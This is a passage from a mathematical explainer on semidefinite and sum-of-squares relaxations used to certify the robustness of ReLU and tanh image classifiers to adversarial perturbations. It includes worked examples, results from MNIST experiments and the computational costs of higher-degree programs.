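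The linear constraints only involve products within a layer or between neighbouring layers, so the full matrix has entries that no constraint uses, such as the product of a pixel and a third-layer neuron. Boyer and colleagues therefore use one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and require the matrices to agree on the layer they share. For the network just described, these would have 985, 301 and 151 rows. The relaxation stays as tight, because positive semidefinite blocks that overlap in a chain and agree on the overlaps can always be extended to a full positive semidefinite matrix.

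Boyer and colleagues also use one larger semidefinite program in place of a separate one for each wrong class, which would mean nine programs for ten digits. They add a variable βⱼ for each wrong class j, with βⱼ² = βⱼ so that it is 0 or 1, and require the βs to add up to 1. The objective is the correct class's score minus the sum over j of βⱼ times class j's score. This is still quadratic, and its exact minimum is the smallest of the separate margins.

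### Activations as vectors on a circle

Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products, so each row of the moment matrix corresponds to a vector. Let e be the vector for the constant 1, and use the name of each pixel or neuron for its vector too. Then Ẽ[xz] is the inner product of x and z, and the condition Ẽ[1] = 1 means that e has length 1. Ẽ[x] is the component of x along e, and Ẽ[x²] is the squared length of x. For a single real input, all the vectors lie along e. In a fictitious attack they may point in other directions, as the three arrows at 120 degrees did.

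The constraint on a pixel confines its vector to a ball of radius (u − l)/2 centred at ((l + u)/2)e. The ReLU equation makes z perpendicular to z − y, so by Thales's theorem z lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to y. This sphere meets the plane containing e and y in a circle, and the two linear conditions keep only the arc where the projection of z onto e is at least zero and at least that of y.

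The circle has its centre at y/2 and a radius of half the length of y, so the largest projection it allows is

Ẽ[z] ≤ ½(Ẽ[y] + √Ẽ[y²]).

If y lies along e, the root is |y| and the right-hand side is exactly max(y, 0). If y does not lie along e, it is longer than its projection onto e and the bound rises. Some of that rise is legitimate. For example, if the input is −1 or +1 with equal probability, its mean is 0 but the neuron's mean output is ½, which the formula allows. If the input is instead 0 or 2 with equal probability, its mean is 1 and its mean square is 2, so the formula allows a mean output of ½(1 + √2) ≈ 1.207, although the true mean output is 1.

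The most common alternative is the triangle relaxation, which treats each neuron separately and uses only linear constraints. For an undecided neuron with input between l < 0 and u > 0, it requires

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The last line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. No convex description of a single neuron can be tighter than this triangle, and the semidefinite program can be looser. If y ranges from −1 to 3 and has mean 0, the triangle limits z to 0.75, but the circle allows √3/2 ≈ 0.87. The upper edge of the triangle comes from multiplying two inequalities together:

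u(y − l) − (u − l)z = (u − z)(y − l − z) − z(z − y).

Both factors of the first product are nonnegative over the whole range, and the second product is zero. A degree-2 proof that may not multiply inequalities together cannot use this identity. Boyer and colleagues add the triangle's upper edge to the semidefinite program as a constraint, along with selected products of other known inequalities.

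### Bounds on the hidden neurons

The program limits the squares of the pixels directly, but it limits the squares of later activations only through the layers in between. Longer vectors mean larger circles, so slack in one layer creates more slack in the next. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore add the constraint (z − l)(z − u) ≤ 0, with precomputed limits l and u, for each hidden neuron that feeds another layer.

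The limits on each neuron's value come from interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer. If a neuron receives 2a − 3b, the upper limit on its input is twice the upper limit of a minus three times the lower limit of b. The calculation is fast but ignores how neurons depend on each other. If a and b each range from 0 to 2, it gives a range of 0 to 4 for a + b, even in a network where the sum can never exceed 2. Crude as these limits are, the program that Raghunathan and colleagues tested certified almost nothing without them. However, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that the limits make the programs for deep networks harder to solve.

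The limits also show which neurons are undecided. In *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) delete every neuron whose input is never positive and replace every neuron whose input is never negative with the identity z = y. This shrinks the matrix and tightens the bound. For an input that is 0 or 2, knowing that it is never negative would bring the mean output back from 1.207 to 1.

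### Two neurons worked through

Raghunathan and colleagues compare the two relaxations on a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, and two neurons,

z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The task is to maximize z₁ + z₂. If both neurons are on, the sum is 2x₁. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. The true maximum is therefore 2, for instance at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

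Each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper edges of the triangle relaxation are z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The relaxation reaches this bound at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it allows each neuron to output 1.5, although the true output of each is 1.

The degree-2 bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. Its proof uses three squares. Expand the first and use the ReLU equation z₁² = z₁(x₁ + x₂) to cancel two terms:

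(z₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/√2)² = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 + ½ + (x₁ + x₂)/√2 − √2z₁.

The square (z₂ − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1/√2)² expands in the same way, with −x₂ in place of x₂. The sum of the two squares cannot be negative, so

√2(z₁ + z₂) ≤ 1 + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + √2x₁.

Here x₁² and x₂² are at most 1. Since the third square, (1 − x₁)², is nonnegative, x₁ ≤ (1 + x₁²)/2 ≤ 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2 + √2, and dividing by √2 gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + √2. Written as a single identity, the proof multiplies each neuron's equation by −1/√2, 1 − x₁² by (2 + √2)/4 and 1 − x₂² by √2/4. It never uses z ≥ 0 or z ≥ y.

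A pseudodistribution shows that no degree-2 proof can do better. Let e and f be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with e standing for the constant 1 as before, and set

x₁ = e,  x₂ = f,  z₁ = 1.207e + 0.5f,  z₂ = 1.207e − 0.5f,

where 1.207 is short for ½ + 1/√2. The inner products of these vectors form the moment matrix:

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
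| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| z₁ | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| z₂ | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

A table of inner products is always positive semidefinite, so only the other constraints need checking. Both inputs have mean square 1, which is allowed. The first neuron's input has mean 1 + 0 = 1, and the supposed mean of its output z₁ is 1.207, which is above both 0 and 1. Its equation requires Ẽ[z₁²] = Ẽ[x₁z₁] + Ẽ[x₂z₁], which holds because 1.707 = 1.207 + 0.5. The second neuron satisfies the same constraints with the sign of x₂ reversed. The supposed mean of z₁ + z₂ is 2.414, equal to the bound.

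In a real distribution with the same moments of x₁ and x₂, x₁ must always equal 1, because its mean and mean square are both 1 and its variance is therefore zero. Since x₂ has mean 0 and mean square 1 but stays between −1 and 1, it must be −1 or +1 with equal probability. Then z₁ = 1 + x₂ and z₂ = 1 − x₂ are each 0 or 2, with mean 1, so their means cannot be 1.207. The entry for z₁z₂ is also impossible, because one of the two neurons is always zero and their product must have mean 0.

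How much this matters depends on the rest of the network. If the margin is 2.7 − z₁ − z₂, its true minimum is 0.7. The degree-2 bound of about 0.29 certifies the network, while the triangle bound of −0.3 does not. If the margin is 2.2 − z₁ − z₂, the network is still robust, but both bounds are negative, so neither certifies it.

Adding the triangle's upper edges to the semidefinite program would not lower the bound here, since they allow each neuron a mean of 1.5. Neither would the limits 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, which only require Ẽ[z₁²] ≤ 2Ẽ[z₁], or 1.707 ≤ 2.414. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger test. It splits each neuron's input into its positive and negative parts and requires the product of any two parts to have a nonnegative pseudo-expectation. The negative parts here are z₁ − x₁ − x₂ and z₂ − x₁ + x₂. Their vectors are 0.207e − 0.5f and 0.207e + 0.5f, with inner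 product 0.043 − 0.25 = −0.207, so the pseudodistribution fails. No other degree-2 pseudodistribution reaches 1 + √2, because equality in the proof forces all three squares to have pseudo-expectation zero, which fixes every entry of the table. The test therefore lowers the bound.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. No finite set of polynomial constraints describes these curves exactly, so the encoding has to enclose each curve in a larger region. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, borrow a tool for this from control theory, the sector constraint

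(z − αy)(z − βy) ≤ 0.

A sector constraint confines the point (y, z), where y is a neuron's input and z is its output, to the region between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. ReLU lies exactly on the boundary of the sector with slopes 0 and 1, so its encoding can use an equation. The tanh curve runs through the interior of the same sector, so the constraint also admits many points that are not on the curve.

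Bounding y narrows the sector. If y lies between −2 and 2, the lower slope can rise from 0 to tanh(2)/2 ≈ 0.48. At y = 1, where tanh is 0.76, the constraint then allows values from 0.48 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

For the sigmoid, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, give the sector

(z − 0.5)(0.25y + 0.5 − z) ≥ 0.

At y = 4 the sigmoid is 0.98, but this sector allows any value from 0.5 to 1.5. Newton and Papachristodoulou tighten it with two overlapping sectors, one for each half of the curve, which doubles the number of inequalities per neuron.

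Fazlyab and colleagues add constraints that link pairs of neurons. The slope of tanh or ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so any two neurons with inputs y and y′ and outputs z and z′ satisfy (z − z′)(z − z′ − y + y′) ≤ 0, even if they are in different layers. A network with 350 hidden neurons has 61,075 such pairs. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these constraints out because there are so many of them and because links between distant layers would prevent the split into smaller matrices.

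Khalife and colleagues construct tighter enclosures and use sums of squares to prove them valid. They fit quadratic inequalities to sample points on and off the tanh curve. This doesn't guarantee that the inequalities hold between the samples, so they then look for a sum-of-squares proof that each one holds along the whole curve. Such a proof needs polynomials, so they divide the range from −20 to 20 into ten pieces, approximate tanh on each piece by a polynomial with a known maximum error, and prove the inequality for every point within that error. They use the resulting nine quadratic constraints for every neuron in the semidefinite program.

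On random tanh networks of 27 different shapes, the same program gave output ranges that were 39% to 95% wider when it used only the basic sector and the limit z² ≤ 1 instead of this set. The program took longer to solve with this set, about 378 seconds instead of 18 for the largest shape, which had six hidden layers of 64 neurons.

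## How tight is the degree-2 certificate, and what does a failure mean?

In the two-neuron example, the triangle relaxation gave a bound of 3, the degree-2 program gave 2.414, and the true maximum was 2. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations grows with network size, at least when the weights are random. Their Proposition 1 compares the two upper bounds on the sum of m hidden neurons, given d inputs between −1 and 1 and weights that are −1 or +1 with equal probability. The triangle bound is at least md/2. The degree-2 bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, except with probability e^−(m+d).

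The linear half of the proof needs only one fictitious attack, in which every input is zero. Each neuron then receives 0, but because its input could range from −d to d, the upper edge of the triangle allows an output of d/2. All m neurons can output d/2 at once, for a total of md/2, although the real network outputs zero.

For the semidefinite half, let y be a neuron's input and z its output. The ReLU equation z² = yz turns (y − z)² into y² − z², and the average of a square cannot be negative, so Ẽ[z²] ≤ Ẽ[y²]. The sum of the y² over all neurons is at most ‖W‖² times the sum of the x², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The sum of the x² is at most d. Since the square of a sum of m numbers is at most m times the sum of their squares,

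Ẽ[z₁ + … + zₘ] ≤ √m · ‖W‖ · √d.

For random signs, ‖W‖ is very likely at most a constant times √m + √d, which gives the stated bound. The rows of a random matrix point in different directions, so no input can push all the neurons to their limits at once. The linear relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it cannot use this fact.

With d = 784 inputs and m = 500 neurons, the linear bound is at least 196,000. Taking ‖W‖ as √m + √d, or about 50, puts the semidefinite bound near 31,500. Giving each input the sign of the sum of its weights makes the neurons' outputs add up to about 15,000, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 2.1 times the true maximum. The two also grow at the same rate, since these inputs give a total of order d√m and randomly chosen signs give one of order m√d.

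This is a favourable case for the semidefinite program, because every neuron is undecided and all neurons count equally towards the total. *SDP-CROWN* makes a similar comparison for attackers whose change is limited in Euclidean length. Linear bound propagation, which passes linear upper and lower bounds through the layers, has to enclose the ball of possible inputs in a box. For a ball centred at zero, the semidefinite method can tighten the linear bounds by a factor of up to √n for n inputs. With two ReLUs, the factor can reach √2.

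### The 2018 test on handwritten digits

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their program on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, using three networks that had not been trained with this certificate. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons; one of these was trained to keep a bound on its gradient small, and the other to do well under a linear relaxation. The third had three hidden layers and was trained on adversarial examples. For comparison, they attacked each network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the margin and then returns them to the allowed range.

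| Share of images | Gradient-bound network | Linear-bound network | Attack-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite program did not certify | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program did not certify | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Earlier gradient-based method did not certify | 35% | 93% | does not apply |

The linear program did well only on the network trained for it. On a typical image, about 20% of that network's hidden neurons could switch between on and off, compared with 75% in the gradient-bound network. A linear relaxation is exact for neurons that cannot switch, so training that prevents switching also makes the relaxation tight. The semidefinite program did not depend on such training, but it took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, or more than 17 days for 1,000 images. The linear program took 5 minutes per image.

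The true share of images with an adversarial example lies between the first two rows of the table. For the attack-trained network, 9% of the images remain undecided because both the attack and the certificate failed on them. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how close the attack came to succeeding. It left an average margin of 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones, and they suggested that stronger attacks might succeed on many of the uncertified images.

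A later test suggests the opposite for this network. Dathathri and colleagues ran the same relaxation with tighter limits on the hidden neurons, computed by linear bound propagation instead of interval arithmetic. Verified accuracy rose from 83.0% to 91.2%, while the attack left 93.4% of the images correctly classified. Most of the images that withstood the attack but were not originally verified were therefore robust, and the original failures on them were false alarms. With the tighter limits, the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy on 500 images was 1.2, 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points for the three networks.

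One would also expect false alarms to have low margins. On ten images, Dathathri and colleagues solved the original relaxation of the attack-trained network almost exactly, and its bound was on average 0.80 below the margin that the attack reached. A relaxation with an error of that size fails on any image whose true worst margin is smaller than the error, whether or not an attack exists. The error also grows with the size of the network. For a convolutional network with about 20,000 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, the attack left 64.0% of the images correct and the semidefinite method verified 32.8%, so nearly a third were neither successfully attacked nor verified.

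### Reading an attack off the moment matrix

The solution of the semidefinite program sometimes shows which kind of failure has occurred. If the optimal moment matrix has rank one, its first row lists the pixels and neuron values of an actual input, and the margin of that input equals the bound, so the bound is exact. If the bound is negative, the input is an adversarial example. Numerical solvers return tiny nonzero eigenvalues, so a practical test needs a threshold. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, counts a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second.

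A solution with rank above one can still describe real attacks. The toy network with margin 1.5 − |x| has two worst inputs, −1 and 1. The average of their moment matrices is an optimal solution of rank two, yet it describes a real distribution and the bound is exact. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for small semidefinite programs, converge to an optimal solution of the highest possible rank, so they return a mixture in such cases. For this reason, Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if the rank-one solution is unique.

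The pseudo-expectations of the pixels form a candidate input, whatever the rank of the matrix. Each value lies within its pixel's limits because Ẽ[x]² ≤ Ẽ[x²]. In the two-neuron example, the candidate is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The network's output at this input is z₁ + z₂ = 2, which is the true maximum, even though the matrix has rank two and the bound is 2.414. If the margin is 1.9 − z₁ − z₂, the candidate is a real attack because its margin is −0.1. If the margin is 2.2 − z₁ − z₂, the candidate has a margin of 0.2 and the bound is −0.214, so these two values don't settle whether an attack exists.

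### Zhang's conditions for exactness

Zhang studies a version of the problem that asks for the nearest input, in Euclidean distance, that fools the network. The relaxation gives a lower bound on that distance. To make the geometry tractable, Zhang first replaces the condition that a wrong class wins with the condition that the last hidden layer's output is within ρ of a target ẑ. The original condition is the limit as ρ grows without bound and ẑ moves away with it.

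For a single neuron, the task is to find the x nearest to a starting point x̂ with |max(x, 0) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. When this has a solution, the relaxation is tight exactly if

ρ ≥ |ẑ|  or  ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}).

With the target ẑ = 1, the degree-2 certificate is loose when x̂ is zero or negative and ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. This range widens as x̂ becomes more negative.

Take ρ = 0.8, so the neuron must output at least 0.2. The nearest solution to a negative starting point x̂ is x = 0.2, at distance D = 0.2 + |x̂|. The relaxation minimizes Ẽ[(x − x̂)²], which is the squared distance from x̂ to the mean of x, plus the variance of x. A real solution has no variance, but a fictitious one can have a mean below 0.2 if its variance is large enough. Close to x = 0.2, lowering the mean by a small amount δ requires a variance of about 0.9δ and reduces the squared distance by about 2Dδ. Lowering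 the mean therefore lowers the bound once D exceeds 0.45, which means x̂ < −0.25. This matches Zhang's condition.

In terms of vectors, the relaxation is tight only if every optimal vector lies along e, the vector that represents the constant 1. Zhang shows that the allowed vectors for x fill a region bounded by a hyperbola whose axis is e. The closest point of the region to a nearby starting point is the tip of the hyperbola, which lies on the axis. If the starting point is far away, the closest point is on the side of the hyperbola, off the axis, and the solution doesn't correspond to an actual input.

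Adding a layer makes this worse, even a layer that does nothing. Since max(max(x, 0), 0) = max(x, 0), a second ReLU leaves the true distance unchanged. Solving Zhang's two programs for ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.8 gives these lower bounds:

| Starting point | True distance | Bound with one ReLU | Bound with two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| −9 | 9.20 | 5.97 | 0.45 |

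In the last case, the fictitious x has mean −9 and variance 0.2025. The first neuron has mean 0 and the same variance, although its real output would be zero. The second neuron converts that false variance into a mean of 0.22, which satisfies the target condition. With only one ReLU, the target condition applies directly to the first neuron and rules this case out.

Bounds on the hidden neurons' values would prevent such an extreme error. Suppose we ask whether a change of at most 5 can reach the target from −9. The input then never rises above −4, so interval arithmetic shows that the first neuron stays off, which answers the question. Zhang's programs contain no such bounds. The example helps explain why Raghunathan and colleagues' program certified almost nothing without them, and why Dathathri and colleagues gained so much by tightening them.

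For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight in two situations. One is trivial, because the unchanged input already meets the target condition. The other requires

ρ < ẑₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ))  and  every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ to be smaller in size than ẑₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ),

where ẑₘᵢₙ is the smallest entry of the target and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ is a number, at least 1, that grows as the rows of W become closer to dependent. The first inequality keeps ρ below every entry of the target, so all neurons are on at any solution and the network is linear there. The second limits how far the starting point may be from the target. The definition of κ also requires WWᵀ to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs.

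Experiments on MNIST showed the same dependence on depth. Zhang used one image as the starting point and another image's hidden-layer output as the target, with 1,000 pairs per setting. On a convolutional network, the solution always passed the rank-one test when the target was in the first layer, except at very large and very small values of ρ, where the solver had numerical trouble. It never passed when the target was in a deeper layer. These results are for the target version of the problem. Zhang finds that the relaxation of the original problem is usually loose, and the two-neuron example shows that it can be loose with only one hidden layer.

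*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, which encloses all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. The paper gives conditions for exactness for a single neuron and for a single layer whose inputs form an ellipsoid. When each input has its own upper and lower limit, as in the usual threat model for images, the result covers only diagonal weight matrices, for which each neuron depends on a single input and the problem splits into one-neuron problems.

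A certificate needs only a positive bound, however, so the relaxation does not have to be exact. The program certified 82% of the images on the attack-trained network, which has three hidden layers. A loose solution can also contain a real attack. On a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, Zhang found the relaxation loose for all ρ between 0.4 and 60, but the input read off the solution still fooled the network every time.

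### Attack or certificate

For some simpler classifiers, a failed certificate leads to an attack, though possibly a larger one than the threat model allows. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) considers classifiers that return the sign of a quadratic polynomial in n inputs. Given an input and a limit δ on the change to each coordinate, the paper's polynomial-time algorithm, with high probability, either certifies that no adversarial example exists within δ or finds one that changes each coordinate by at most a constant times δ√(log n).

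The algorithm solves the degree-2 program and turns its solution into random inputs. Each coordinate is its pseudo-expectation plus Gaussian noise, correlated so that all variances and covariances match the moment matrix. The average of a quadratic polynomial over these inputs depends only on their means and covariances, so it equals the polynomial's pseudo-expectation. A single draw does at least as well as this average with at least some fixed probability, so a few draws are usually enough to find one that does. The only problem is that Gaussian noise is unbounded. The largest of n such values is typically of order δ√(log n), which accounts for the extra √(log n) factor.

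A degree-2 pseudodistribution over the inputs alone always has the moments of some real distribution, but that distribution may exceed the pixel limits. Similarly, the pseudodistribution in the two-neuron example gives x₁ = 1 and Gaussian values of x₂ with variance 1. The neurons add up to 2 when x₂ is between −1 and 1, and to 1 + |x₂| outside that range, which reaches the bound of 2.414 at |x₂| = √2. The fictitious attack corresponds to a real attack that may change x₂ by about 41% more than its limit allows.

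The factor √(log n) is probably close to the best possible. Awasthi and colleagues show that a smaller factor would improve the best known approximation for a well-studied problem, maximizing a quadratic polynomial over variables that are −1 or +1. Earlier work showed that some power of log n is unavoidable for that problem unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that is only slightly slower than polynomial.

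The argument does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, because neuron values drawn jointly with the inputs from a Gaussian distribution will not be the ReLUs of their inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues instead write max(t, 0) as (t + |t|)/2 and |t| as the largest value of yt for y between −1 and 1. Each neuron that helps the attacker then contributes a product of two variables, and the remaining neurons do not need this step. In their convention, a negative optimum still certifies the input, but the rounding has a guarantee only under extra assumptions about the solution.

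It nevertheless worked well as an attack. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons at δ = 0.3, where it found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 MNIST images on which projected gradient descent had failed. It also succeeded on 297 of 300 images where gradient descent had succeeded. Each program took about 200 seconds. They tried only one wrong class per image, so the method may be able to find more. Failed gradient attacks were therefore poor evidence of robustness for this network, whereas most of the open cases proved safe for the attack-trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues. Neither a low attack margin nor a failed certificate is enough to determine whether an individual image is robust.

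### Tightening an inconclusive bound

If the certificate and the candidate attack both fail, the remaining option is to tighten the relaxation. The simplest way is to use tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, and the most systematic is to raise the degree. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the degree at 2 and add constraints aimed at the solution that caused the failure.

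They first show that adding the constraint Ẽ[(z − y)²] ≥ 0 is useless, where y is a neuron's input and z its output. The constraint comes from multiplying z − y ≥ 0 by itself, and the program already enforces it because it is the average of a square. They conclude that multiplying the linear constraints together only makes the program slower to solve. That is true when a neuron's constraint is multiplied by itself, but products that involve two different neurons can help, as the test from *(DNN)^2* did in the two-neuron example.

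The gap arises because the pseudodistribution can have variance that a real input does not. At a real input, every linear combination t of pixels and neurons satisfies Ẽ[t²] = Ẽ[t]², but the program enforces only Ẽ[t²] ≥ Ẽ[t]². The opposite inequality is not convex, so a semidefinite program cannot include it. However, one can limit the variance by dividing the range of t into pieces. If t lies between a and b, then (t − a)(t − b) ≤ 0, which limits its variance to (b − a)²/4. Halving the width of the pieces therefore cuts the allowed variance to a quarter.

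In the two-neuron example, the false variance is in x₂, which has mean 0 and mean square 1. Splitting the problem into the cases x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 lowers the degree-2 bound on z₁ + z₂ from 2.414 to about 2.19 in each half. This is just enough to certify the network with margin 2.2 − z₁ − z₂, which the semidefinite program and the triangle relaxation both failed to certify before the split.

Solving every case separately becomes slow because each further split doubles the number of cases. Ma and Sojoudi instead use a linear program to look for a single inequality that holds in every case but excludes the current fictitious solution. They add the inequality, solve the semidefinite program again, and repeat, choosing directions in which the current solution violates the missing condition most. The bound never gets worse between rounds, and it converges to the true value as the numbers of cases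 and rounds go to infinity. In the worst case, the method takes exponential time.

They tested it on networks that classify iris flowers from four measurements, with at most ten rounds:

| Hidden layers | Division points | Certified by the ordinary program | Certified with added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| 15 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 15 | 20 | 0% | 100% |

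When the network had ten hidden layers, each flower took between 143 and 166 seconds. The linear programs took more than half of that time, and their size grows with the number of entries in the moment matrix.

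## What do higher degrees buy, and what do they cost?

Raising the degree can tighten the bound further, but the program grows very quickly. At order ω, the moment matrix has one row for every monomial of degree at most ω. With n variables there are C(n + ω, ω) of these, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects out of a. The deepest network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 784 pixels and 350 neurons, so n = 1,134:

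| Order | Degree | Rows | Different moments | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,135 | 644,680 | 10 megabytes |
| 2 | 4 | 644,680 | about 70 billion | 3.3 terabytes |
| 3 | 6 | about 244 million | about 3 × 10^15 | about 480,000 terabytes |

The last column assumes eight bytes per entry. Standard solvers need time as well as storage, because they solve a large system of linear equations at every step. *Tractable hierarchies of convex relaxations for polynomial optimization on the nonnegative orthant* (Mai, Magron and colleagues, 2022) reports timings for the ordinary order-2 program on small problems unrelated to neural networks, using a computer with 31 gigabytes of memory. A problem with 20 variables took 342 seconds, and one with 30 variables took 15,135 seconds, or more than four hours. A problem with 36 variables ran out of memory, although its order-1 program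 took 0.2 seconds.

### What degree 4 adds for one neuron

Boyer and colleagues add the triangle's upper edge to the degree-2 program by hand. This is unnecessary at order 2 because the edge has a degree-3 proof.

Take a neuron whose input y lies between −1 and 3, with output z. Let P = z/3 and Q = z − y, so that P is the output as a share of its maximum and Q is the size of the input when the input is negative. The ReLU equation becomes PQ = 0. The limits on y become 1 + 3P − Q ≥ 0 and 1 − P + Q/3 ≥ 0, and the upper edge of the triangle is 1 − P − Q ≥ 0. Apart from a multiple of PQ, which is zero,

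1 − P − Q = (1 − 2P − Q)²(1 − P + Q/3) + Q²(1 + 3P − Q) + 4P(1 − P)² + ⅔Q(1 − Q)².

Every term on the right is a square times a nonnegative quantity. We can check the identity by setting Q = 0, which turns both sides into 1 − P, and then setting P = 0 instead, which turns both into 1 − Q. Polynomials that agree in both cases can differ only by a multiple of PQ.

A similar proof exists for every undecided neuron with known limits on its input, so the order-2 (degree-4) bound is at least as tight as the triangle bound and the degree-2 bound. If the neuron above has a mean input of 0, for example, going from degree 2 to degree 4 lowers the largest allowed mean output from 0.87 to 0.75, which is the maximum for a real distribution.

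A degree-4 proof can also multiply one neuron's equation by another neuron's value. This constrains the products of different neurons' values, which the triangle relaxation leaves out.

### Splitting the matrix along the layers

The split into pairs of neighbouring layers that Boyer and colleagues use at order 1 also works at higher orders. Newton and Papachristodoulou illustrate it with a very small deep network. It has one input x₀, three layers with a single ReLU each (x₁, x₂ and x₃) and one output x₄. Draw a point for each variable and connect two points if the variables occur in the same constraint. The result is a chain:

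x₀ – x₁ – x₂ – x₃ – x₄

A clique is a group of points that are all connected to each other. The largest cliques in this chain are the four neighbouring pairs. At order 2, the full matrix has 21 rows, while the split version has four matrices with six rows each. The first of these has rows for 1, x₀, x₁, x₀², x₀x₁ and x₁². Neighbouring matrices share some entries. For example, the first two share the pseudo-expectations of x₁ and x₁².

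In a network with more neurons, the cliques are pairs of neighbouring layers. The splitting works for any chordal graph, which is a graph where every cycle of four or more points has an edge between two points that are not next to each other on the cycle. If a graph is not chordal, one can add edges until it is, but this makes the cliques larger. Extra connections in the network also make the cliques larger. If x₀ also feeds directly into the third ReLU, the constraint for that ReLU contains x₀, x₂ and x₃, and the cliques at the start of the network become {x₀, x₁, x₂} and {x₀, x₂, x₃}.

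At order 1 the splitting loses nothing, because every certificate for the whole network splits into certificates for pairs of layers. This follows from a theorem on chordal graphs: a positive semidefinite matrix with zeros for all unconnected pairs is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each clique. For example, a² − 2ab + 2b² − 2bc + c² has no ac term and equals (a − b)² + (b − c)², where neither square contains both a and c.

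At order 2, splitting can give a worse bound than the full order-2 matrix, though the bound is still at least as good as at order 1. A degree-4 proof for the whole network can square an expression that contains variables from distant layers, as long as the mixed terms cancel in the end. The split program does not allow such squares.

The split bounds still converge to the true minimum as the order rises, under conditions that Chen, Magron and colleagues list in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020). Each constraint and each part of the objective must involve the variables of only one clique. Each clique also needs a bound on the sum of its squared variables. Finally, the cliques must have an order in which each clique's overlap with all earlier ones combined lies inside a single earlier clique. In the chain, {x₂, x₃} overlaps with the earlier pairs only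 in x₂, which belongs to {x₁, x₂}.

The last condition lets us glue actual distributions together. Suppose one distribution describes x₀ and x₁, another describes x₁ and x₂, and both give x₁ the same distribution. Drawing x₁ first, then x₀ and x₂ independently, each conditioned on that value of x₁, gives a distribution over all three variables that matches both originals. This construction does not carry over to low-degree pseudodistributions because they do not determine conditional distributions. Two pseudodistributions may therefore agree on x₁ even though no single pseudodistribution over all three variables matches both.

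Term sparsity reduces the size of the problem further by using the pattern of monomials that occur in it. Here the points of the graph are monomials, and two of them are connected if their product occurs in the problem or is a square. The polynomial x⁴ − x² + 1 from the section on Gram matrices has the monomials 1, x and x². The product of 1 and x² occurs in it, but the products of x with 1 and x², which are x and x³, do not, so the matrix splits into one block for 1 and x² and another for x alone. The proof (1 − x²)² + x² fits into these blocks. This splitting can also lose proofs, since a proof may need to combine two monomials whose product cancels out of the final polynomial. Newton and Papachristodoulou use software that combines both kinds of sparsity and can add connections step by step if the first blocks are too small.

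### Degree 4 on small random networks

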